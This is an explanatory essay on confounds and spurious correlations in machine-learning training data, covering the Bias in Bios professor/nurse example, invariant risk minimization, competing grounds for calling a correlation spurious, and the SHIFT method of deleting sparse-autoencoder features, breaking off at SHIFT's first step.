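# Removing Confounds and Bias from AI Training Data and Models, and Who Decides What Counts as a Confound

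## What a confound is, and why the data alone cannot identify it

In machine learning, a confound is a signal that predicts the labels in a training set but that the model's makers do not want it to use. A system that sorts job applications may pick up the applicant's gender. A system that reads chest X-rays may pick up a metal marker that shows which hospital took the picture. Researchers remove such signals by editing the model's internal features, instructing the model in words, or changing the training data. All of these methods require someone to know which signal is the confound, and that is hard to tell from the training data.

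The running example comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 professional biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography begins with a sentence that states the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence, kept the occupation as the label, and trained models to predict it from the remaining text. In the case of Nancy Lee, an invented example, that text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which sorts everyone into men and women, and they acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither category.

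A model that does this job is called a classifier. It takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A typical text classifier has two parts. A language model converts the biography into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and researchers call the list at one layer an activation. A small final step then weighs the numbers in an activation and picks a label. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier gets as many examples right as it can, using any pattern that helps.

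In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made a deliberately difficult version of this dataset. They kept only professors and nurses and built two sets. In the ambiguous set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender carries no information about profession.

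Suppose the ambiguous training set holds 100 male professors and 100 female nurses. A rule based on the work described gets all 200 right if it identifies the work correctly. A rule that calls every man a professor and every woman a nurse also gets all 200 right. Because the set contains no male nurses or female professors, a rule can label each of those groups either way without affecting its score. Four rules therefore get a perfect score, including these two. They give different answers on a balanced set with 50 male professors, 50 female professors, 50 male nurses and 50 female nurses.

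| The rule answers "nurse" if | Ambiguous set | Balanced set | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| the work is a nurse's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the person is a woman | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| both hold | 100% | 75% | 0% (male nurses) |
| either holds | 100% | 75% | 0% (female professors) |

The last column gives worst-group accuracy, which is the rule's accuracy on the combination of profession and gender it handles worst. Researchers report it because an average can hide failure on an entire group. A rule can score 75% overall and still get every male nurse wrong. Real classifiers score somewhere between the rows. Before any correction, the classifier Marks and colleagues trained on the ambiguous set scored 61.9% on the balanced set and 24.4% in its worst group. Testing on a held-out part of the ambiguous set would not have revealed the problem, since all four rules pass that test too.

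### Confound, shortcut, proxy, bias

In the ambiguous set, gender is the confound and the work described in the text is the intended signal. A confound is part of the data, while a shortcut is a way a model uses it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A model can train on confounded data without taking the shortcut if it happens to learn the rule in the top row of the table.

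A proxy is a feature that reveals another. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained a second model to guess gender from the remaining words. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the model was right 65.5% or 68.2% of the time, depending on its type. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most predictive. The occupation classifier also relied more on "women" once the pronouns were gone.

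Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's outputs that depends on a signal somebody has judged illegitimate, usually membership of a social group. The same researchers measured it as a gap in true positive rates. Their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made the imbalance worse. Shortcuts and biases often occur together, but not always. For some occupations the classifier gave weight to the word "women" and still showed little or no gap between the sexes. A photo classifier that relies on grass to find cows also takes a shortcut, but it doesn't wrong any social group.

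One way to look for bias is a paired test, which changes only the signs of group membership in a document and compares the resulting decisions. Economists had done this with fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from biographies and swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she", and the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the model. This shows how the classifier would treat the same text with the other pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is arguably more interesting to ask how the classifier would treat the same person had that person been of the other gender, but answering that would require changing everything else in the biography that goes with gender.

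### Spurious in statistics and spurious in machine learning

The standard example of a confound is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A classifier is trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The cow example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that a commercial recognition service identified a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence but missed one at the seaside. The paper's own experiment tested a classifier on images from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier got about 19% of images wrong at camera sites it had seen in training and 41% at new ones.

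Machine-learning researchers would call the link between cows and grass a spurious correlation, but statisticians use the term more strictly. Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that a correlation is spurious in statistics if it is non-causal, meaning that it arose by chance or that a third variable drives both sides. For example, the moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated though neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it would still be quite useful for predicting tides. The correlation between cows and grass has a sound causal explanation, because cows eat grass, but an animal classifier still should not rely on it. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that very few papers relied on a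 formal causal definition. Researchers instead call correlations spurious for a variety of reasons.

"Confounder" has drifted in the same way. In causal analysis it means a common cause of two variables. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies this definition to a standard dataset of landbirds, mostly pictured in front of land, and waterbirds, mostly pictured in front of water. On the survey's causal reading, a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and which category it belongs to. The confounder is therefore the bird's own characteristics, which are what the model should use to classify it. The background, which many machine-learning papers would call the confounder, is only an effect. The survey recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, but the looser usage persists, in which a confound is any predictive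 but unwanted signal, whatever produced the correlation.

A common cause is only one source of spurious correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) adds two more: the label may itself cause the feature, or a selection process may filter which examples reach the dataset. The ambiguous set is a clear example of selection, because Marks and colleagues made gender correlate perfectly with profession by leaving out the people who didn't fit the pattern.

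None of these causal explanations settles whether the signal is unwanted, because that depends on the task. If someone wanted to sort the same bird survey pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird a distraction, even though the pictures hadn't changed.

### Why the fit does not settle it

The ambiguous set is an extreme case of a general difficulty, which one can set out as an argument:

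1. Many functions fit the same finite set of examples equally well.
2. How well a function fits does not show whether it is the one that somebody intended.
3. So whatever picks out the intended function has to come from outside the examples.

Hardly anyone disputes that many functions fit the same training data. Bell and Wang say infinitely many do. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. A standard network learned location, and did no better than chance once location no longer predicted the answer. Most people would have used shape, but Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that no network could infer it from those training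 pictures.

Models that score equally well on fresh test data can still behave differently, so a good score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested this on working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The same model was trained several times on the same data, with changes only to arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data from the same source but diverged on stress tests, which probe one particular behaviour. The paper concludes that a procedure that looks only at the score returns an arbitrary one of the models that score well.

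A preference for simple functions breaks the tie, but often in favour of the confound. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that spurious signals are often simpler to detect than the phenomenon of interest, and a large green area is easier to find than a cow. The preference also comes from outside the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, so the engineer's choice of architecture would have broken the tie.

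Sometimes a confound fits the training data better than the intended feature does. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on this data, higher than any rule based on shape alone could. When they reversed the colours, it scored 17.1%. More training examples of the same kind would only have reinforced the model's reliance on colour. Marks and colleagues argue that the fundamental problem with unintended signals is that they are unintended, regardless of how well they predict.

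Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) give a formal version of the argument in *ZIN*. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, and a yes-or-no label, in data pooled from two sources of equal size. A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B agrees 85% of the time. Both agree with it in 63.75% of cases, only A in 11.25%, only B in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different causal processes could produce these figures. In the first, A causes the label, and B is a by-product of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second, B causes the label, and A is the by-product, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. A learner that sees only the pooled data cannot tell which process produced it, and whichever feature it relies on is the unreliable one under one of the two processes. Lin and colleagues proved that for any pooled distribution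 of the kind they consider, some other process generates the same data but makes different features the reliable ones.

### Whether several datasets can do the choosing

The same example contains the best objection to the argument. If the two sources are kept separate, the two histories no longer look alike. If A is the cause, a "yes" on A means a 75% chance of a "yes" label in both sources, while a "yes" on B means an 80% chance in one and 90% in the other. If B is the cause, the figure for B is 85% in both sources and the figure for A differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this observation. In their thought experiment, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in another, and that difference identifies the grass as the confound. Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier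 is the best possible in every environment, their term for a separate source. Features whose relation to the label changes between environments fail that condition. On the coloured digits, the method's accuracy with the colours reversed was 66.9%, against 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a model that saw only grey images.

Lin and colleagues ran the method on both histories, with a second version of the digits in which colour is the steady signal and shape the drifting one. They also tried EIIL, a method that has to guess the environments from pooled data. These are the accuracies after the drifting signal has changed:

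| Method | Told the environments? | Shape is steady | Colour is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well on the version where its built-in assumption holds and fails badly on the other. Only the method that is told where each example came from does well on both. The objection is therefore partly right, since data can identify the confound if it comes already divided into the right groups.

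But someone has to decide how to split the data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a dataset into random halves doesn't help, because both follow the same distribution, and that splitting it along an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stability one is looking for. Results on text support this. Grunenwald and colleagues compared invariant risk minimization with ordinary training in nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. When they reversed the shortcut, invariant risk minimization did better in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data that resembled the training set. They had planted the shortcuts themselves, though, and built the environments so that the strength of each shortcut varied. In earlier work on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows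 from another) that they review, the method helped little when researchers used the text's natural genres as environments, and did better when they constructed environments to differ in a bias they already knew about.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is impossible in general to work out from a few environments what will stay stable across all of them, unless one adds conditions on how the environments relate. The practical version of invariant risk minimization can also miss the stable signal even with infinitely many training environments. In one of the paper's examples, its loss on the reversed test is 0.38, worse than 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal version.

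Even a perfected method would find stable predictors, which are not necessarily the ones a person wants. In the right-hand column of the table, someone who wanted a digit reader would have received an excellent colour detector. If women make up the same majority of nurses in every country that supplies data, gender is a stable predictor of nursing and the method has no basis for dropping it. The ambiguous set is even harder to fix. Dividing it differently doesn't help, because it contains no male nurses or female professors, the only cases that could distinguish the rules.

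Another approach, based on causal inference, is to keep the features that cause the label and discard the rest. Kamath and colleagues point out that this usually requires assuming a causal graph, a diagram of which variable affects which, and that such a graph makes little sense for the raw pixels of a photograph. Testing a causal claim directly requires changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes, which a fixed training set doesn't allow. Researchers disagree about how much causal structure they can recover from such data; Bell and Wang cite views ranging from "in principle possible" to "hopeless task". In biographies, people's professions shape what the text mentions, and hardly the other way round, so keeping only causes would discard the intended signal along with the confound. Grunenwald and colleagues found that looking for stability can still work on a similar task,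 where a film's genre shapes the description of its plot. But this requires the class proportions to stay the same across environments, which someone also has to know or arrange.

Collecting a balanced dataset removes the correlation between profession and gender, but whoever collects it has already chosen gender as the attribute to balance. The same professors and nurses may still be badly unbalanced by university, country or length of biography, and a model can learn to rely on any of these.

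Some recent work tries to find the confound without any labels for it, relying instead on an assumption from outside the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower dataset. It assumes that "spurious means surprising", meaning that the confound and the task were unrelated in the broad mass of text the model first learned from, so their sudden association produces an unusually strong training signal. That is plausible for the paper's own example, a persona that slips in along with the training examples. It seems much less plausible for a dataset in which all the nurses are women. Ordinary text already associates nursing with women, so the association would hardly be surprising, and the method could well fail to remove gender.

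## On what grounds a correlation is ruled out

Surprise is an unusual reason for calling a correlation spurious. To find the more common reasons, Bell and Wang read machine-learning papers and recorded why researchers objected to the correlations they tried to remove. They searched conferences, journals and preprints for "spuriousness" and "spurious correlations", and checked the bibliographies of the papers they found. For the first version, *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), they reviewed 200 papers and analysed 65 in depth, revising their categories as they went. For the 2026 version in the journal *Big Data & Society*, they started from 713 papers and coded 287.

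Only 4% of the papers gave a causal reason for ruling out a correlation. Four other grounds were far more common, and some papers gave more than one. Each ground implies a different remedy.

| Ground | Share of papers | A model should use only correlations that | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 44% | hold on data it has not seen | test on data from elsewhere, and vary the confound in training |
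| Relevance | 36% | bear on the task | ask an expert which features are irrelevant, and delete them |
| Harmfulness | 28% | do no harm | compare errors across groups, and correct the worst |
| Human-likeness | 18% | a person would use for the same task | compare the model's reasons with an expert's |

A correlation can be tested causally, but the test takes work, and someone must first suspect a third variable. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies AI agents that store records of earlier tasks and reuse them. It accepts a correlation in those records as spurious only if the correlation disappears when the suspected variable is held fixed, and if editing the records to break the suspected link supports the same conclusion. By this test, the tides and the brightness of the night would count as spuriously correlated, because one no longer predicts the other on nights with the same moon.

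### The hospital's metal marker

Bell and Wang illustrate the four grounds with a study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on images from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers scored the neural network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

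The network scored 0.931 on new images pooled from Mount Sinai and NIH, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled data. Much of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

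To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the network scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. When both rates were 5%, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. Balancing the rates nearly removed the gap, mostly by lowering the inflated score on images from the original hospitals.

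The finding about the metal marker comes from a separate experiment. Technicians place the marker on the patient to show left from right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and a heatmap showed that the marker strongly influenced it. Bell and Wang mistakenly describe this as the pneumonia network's heatmap. The study shows that pneumonia networks exploited the hospital, but not that they used the marker to do so. Covering the marker wouldn't have hidden the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

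If a pneumonia model does rely on the marker, one objection is that the marker is irrelevant because it has nothing to do with the lungs. That objection is decisive if the task is to read the lungs in the image. But if the task is to estimate how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, the hospital that the marker identifies is relevant. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and a doctor would want to know that a patient was that unstable.

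*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it is between the label and a feature that isn't on a list of input features relevant to the task, but somebody still has to write that list. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph of a person holding up a freshly caught fish, which the image collection ImageNet labels "tench". Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a label for "tench" but not for "angler".

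In medicine, doctors are the natural people to write such a list. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to use clinical expertise to flag variables that are implausible causes of the outcome but occur alongside it because of equipment or hospital routine. Experts can flag only the confounds they think of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with 100% accuracy. They learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the emergency department's scanner stored its images with the colours inverted.

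The marker fails on generalizability because the correlation doesn't hold in Indiana. The remedy is to test at outside hospitals and, as the surgical checklist recommends, to collect data in which the confound varies within every class. But a developer has to specify where the correlation should hold. Bell and Wang point out that if it must hold under every possible distribution of data, all correlations are spurious, because each one fails under some distribution. A model built only for Mount Sinai and the NIH could keep using the marker as long as their patients stayed the same.

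A radiologist wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker, so the model also fails the standard of human-likeness. The remedy is to show clinicians what the model relied on and ask whether they would have relied on it too. Bell and Wang think this may be the right standard where doctors won't use a system they don't trust. Its weakness is that nobody has a complete account of how people see and reason. Much of the psychological evidence comes from Western, educated participants, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies.

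A correlation can be ruled out because relying on it could harm patients. A model that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia could give an NIH patient with the disease too low a score, and a doctor who trusted the model might miss the disease. The remedy is to count such errors separately for each hospital and patient group, which requires deciding which errors matter most.

### Where the grounds disagree

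All four grounds count against the marker, so it hardly matters which one a developer applies. In other cases, whether to keep the signal depends on the ground chosen.

Researchers at Mayo Clinic developed REDMOD, a system that looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans before a tumour is visible. It measures hundreds of features of the tissue's texture and structure. They tested it on scans that doctors had originally read as normal, some from patients later diagnosed with the disease. The system identified 73% of these early cancers, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed the same scans found 38.9%, according to HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage*. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the system found 68% and the radiologists 23%.

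A developer who insisted on human-likeness would have to discard this signal, since radiologists mostly can't see it. By the relevance standard, it should stay if it really is an early sign of cancer. Because people can't check the signal by eye, the case for keeping it depends heavily on tests in outside groups. The evidence on generalizability is encouraging but incomplete. REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people in one outside group and 87.5% of 80 in another, but those tests measured only how it handles people without cancer. It wrongly flagged between an eighth and a fifth of them, a harm to weigh against the cancers found early. HospiMedica's *Automated AI Tool Detects Early Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT* reports that the researchers also acknowledge the lack of ethnic diversity among their patients as a limitation.

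Zech and colleagues describe a correlation that may generalize without being clinically relevant. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A model may learn to detect the tube, and because the treatment is common, the correlation may well hold at other hospitals. The model could still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. Adding ordinary data from more hospitals would not expose the problem.

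Stable correlations can also be socially harmful. Bell and Wang's main example is the detection of abusive comments online. Minority groups receive a great deal of abuse, so the correlation between mentioning such a group and abuse is real and stable. But a filter that relies on it will also penalise innocent mentions, and detection systems have rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Similarly, an image generator that always draws a woman when asked for "a nurse" relies on a real correlation, since most nurses in the world are women, but a developer can still reasonably object that it reinforces a stereotype. If generalizability were the only ground for ruling out a correlation, there would be little reason to intervene.

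*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats its method's failure to identify natural correlations as correct behaviour, on the view that these correlations are not spurious. It also advises users to inspect what the method finds and judge whether it is worth removing.

A correlation can count as harmful because it involves a protected attribute or because it does actual harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender. Researchers routinely treat this correlation as spurious because gender is a protected attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does significant harm. In résumé screening, avoiding harm conflicts with human-likeness. A developer may want the model to judge candidates as a good recruiter would, but recruiters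 have prejudices that a faithful copy would share.

### Features that are irrelevant and features that are needed

The four grounds are reasons for not wanting a model to rely on a feature, but they don't distinguish a feature the model should ignore altogether from one it should use along with others. That distinction matters for *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, which counts a correlation as spurious whenever an attribute changes the probability of a label. By that definition, the word "not" is spurious in film reviews if it appears more often in negative ones, even though no one could understand the reviews without it.

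*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the two cases with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. Both concern what would happen to the correct label, not the model's output, if someone edited the text.

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits.
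- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that the label would appear if one added the feature.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every feature of language spurious, because some context can nearly always override a feature, so they suggest treating a feature as acceptable if its sufficiency is high. They call a low-sufficiency feature irrelevant if its necessity is low and necessary if its necessity is high.

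Their examples come from natural language inference and have three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To create an irrelevant feature, they put two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence in a quarter of the examples, and gave 90% of those examples the neutral label. A model can use the exclamation marks to predict the label, but deleting or adding them never changes whether one sentence follows from another, so their necessity and sufficiency are both zero.

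Word overlap, by contrast, has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and the two sentences share most of their words. Replacing one shared word in the second sentence usually changes the label, so necessity is high. "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard" don't follow from the first sentence, though "An actor paid the doctor" still does. Sufficiency is low because "The doctor paid the actor" also reuses the words of the first sentence but doesn't follow from it.

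Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and then labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the exclamation marks. The sample is tiny, but the contrast is large and is what one would expect from the meaning of the sentences.

Changing "she" to "he" in the biography of a professor or nurse doesn't change the person's profession, so in that sense the pronoun is irrelevant. The word "women" is harder to classify. In "she mentors young women" it may have little to do with the job, but in "a nurse specialising in women's health" it describes the work. A method that removes everything associated with gender could also remove some of the information the model is meant to use.

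### What happens when one deletes or balances them

Joshi and colleagues tested deleting two features, word overlap and exclamation marks, from RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on data in which the feature to be deleted no longer predicted the label. They repeatedly found and removed the directions in the model's activations that revealed the feature. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy on the task had fallen, most sharply on sentence pairs that share many words but where the second doesn't follow from the first. A model that relies on overlap alone is most likely to get these pairs wrong. Removing the exclamation-mark feature did no significant damage.

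The features a model needs work in combination with others. To understand "not good", for example, a model has to represent both words together, which it can't do if someone has removed every trace of "not".

Balancing leaves the feature in place and removes only its correlation with the label. If equal numbers of positive and negative reviews contain "not", the model can no longer rely on treating "not" as negative, and it sees more difficult cases, such as double negatives, that could teach it what the word does. Balancing can teach a model to use the feature properly, but Joshi and colleagues found that it doesn't guarantee equal performance with and without it. A model they trained only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, with balanced labels, did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. In the same experiment with exclamation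 marks, accuracy hardly varied between the groups.

They suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A model can infer "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" if it has learned that "whole" and "entire" mean the same. To infer that someone living in northern Canada lives somewhere cold, it must have learned about the climate there. The result shows that equal label counts can't supply knowledge that the examples lack. It doesn't show that balancing fails in ordinary use, because training on one group alone is a harsher test than training on a balanced mixture of both.

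Joshi and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's activations, to test how easily the feature can still be detected after various kinds of debiasing. They measured how much the activations shorten a record of which examples have the feature. A score of 1 means the activations don't shorten the record at all, and higher scores mean the feature is easier to detect.

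| Training method | Negation (needed) | Word overlap (needed) | Exclamation marks (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling, which drops examples until the data balance | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts, which favours examples the confound does not predict | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
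| Debiased focal loss, which does the same by another formula | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

None of the methods made the needed features harder to read, and most made them slightly easier. Two methods made the exclamation marks much harder to read, a third made them slightly harder, and the fourth made them no harder. Even where the marks became less prominent, a probe could still detect them with at least 97.7% accuracy.

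Joshi and colleagues show the difference more clearly with artificial data. Each input is a sequence of ten whole numbers, and the feature is whether the number 2 appears in it. In the first task, the answer is "yes" if the first two numbers match, so the 2 is irrelevant. In the second task, the presence of a 2 reverses that answer. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the answer, the feature became harder to read from models trained on the first task. It stayed easy to read from models trained on the second, which needed it to answer correctly, even when the 2 on its own carried no information about the answer. So an auditor who finds that a feature is still readable after debiasing can't conclude from this alone that the model is misusing it.

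Features that a task needs are also harder to test. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and see whether the output changes, as a paired test does with names. But deleting "not" from a sentence should change the output, so a change there doesn't indicate a problem. The tester can instead keep the feature and vary what surrounds it, but then the result depends on the surroundings. RoBERTa-large was tested on two sets of sentence pairs that share many words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on one set and 93.6% on the other. The first, a challenge set called HANS, used constructions that were rare in the model's training data, so some of the model's errors may have had little to do with word overlap.

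### Whether a survey of papers can settle anything

Bell and Wang's count of the reasons researchers give doesn't show which reasons are good, and it may not show what researchers believe. Researchers have to motivate their methods, and Bell and Wang observe that they more often use these grounds as motivation, leaving spuriousness loosely defined, than use them to define it. The count also depends on the search terms. A survey that started from "fairness" would presumably have found harmfulness in far more than 28% of papers.

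They can accept most of this. They criticise each of the four grounds and don't present them as correct or complete. They mainly claim that the data alone rarely determine whether a correlation is spurious, and that anyone who wants a more objective standard has to supply one. The causal definition doesn't provide one, as the example of cows and grass showed. Necessity and sufficiency look more promising because they concern the correct label, not anyone's preferences, but someone still has to say what the correct label would be after each edit. Joshi and colleagues could do this for their 20 examples because people mostly agree about when one sentence follows from another, though they agree much less about who deserves a job interview.

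When the grounds conflict, Bell and Wang recommend weighing them case by case, with human-likeness prominent in medical imaging and harmfulness in résumé screening, but they give no rule for doing so. Somebody has to choose what a model is for. But once a hospital has decided to look for untreated collapsed lungs, it can measure whether reliance on chest tubes makes the model miss them. A developer who calls the tubes a legitimate signal for that purpose is mistaken, so Bell and Wang go too far when they write that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder".

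## Deleting interpretable features that a person judges irrelevant

Once a hospital has decided what its model is for, it still has to find out which signals the model uses and remove the unwanted ones. Marks and colleagues proposed doing both with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which splits the model's activations into features that people can interpret, so that a person can delete those they judge irrelevant to the task. They designed it for data like their set of male professors and female nurses, where the labels match both gender and profession, so they can't be used to tell which is the confound.

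### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. One neuron that influenced the biography classifier responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to text containing capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

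A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation x, the sum is

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Each f(x) is the strength of that feature in this particular activation, and is zero for most features. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The SAE learns its directions from ordinary text by minimising

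size of ε(x) + λ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should learn.

For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. At the outputs of the model's layers, an average of 54 to 108 of these features were active on each token (a word or part of a word). They asked machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The SAE features with the most influence on the biography task averaged 81.5, and the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. They acknowledge that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

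The error term limits how much deleting features can achieve. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. Ablating a feature leaves the error term in place, so the classifier can still use any information about gender that the error term contains.

### Estimating a feature's effect on the output

SHIFT uses SAEs at 16 places in Pythia, each with more than 30,000 features, so nobody could inspect them all. The first task is to find the few that affect the classifier's answers. Marks and colleagues measure this by a feature's indirect effect, which is the change in some measure m of the output when one sets the feature to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

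indirect effect = m(x, with f set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession, so a higher m means a worse answer. A feature has a positive effect if removing it makes the classifier worse.

Measuring this exactly would mean running the model again for every feature. The researchers instead use the slope of m, meaning how fast it changes as the feature's strength changes, and assume that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero:

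indirect effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to f) × (0 − f)

Suppose a feature has strength 2, and each extra unit of strength would lower m by 0.3. The slope is −0.3, and removing the feature changes its strength by −2, so the estimated effect on m is −0.3 × −2 = 0.6. A standard calculation called backpropagation gives the slopes for all the features at once. The shortcut is accurate for most of the model but underestimates effects in the earliest layers, where the slope changes as the feature's strength is reduced to zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero, which is slower but more accurate.

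They add up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, average these totals across biographies, and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold. For the Pythia classifier, this left 67 features. A feature with a large effect can be legitimate or illegitimate, since in the ambiguous set a feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" both help the classifier get the right answer.

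### The four steps of SHIFT

1. Compute the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
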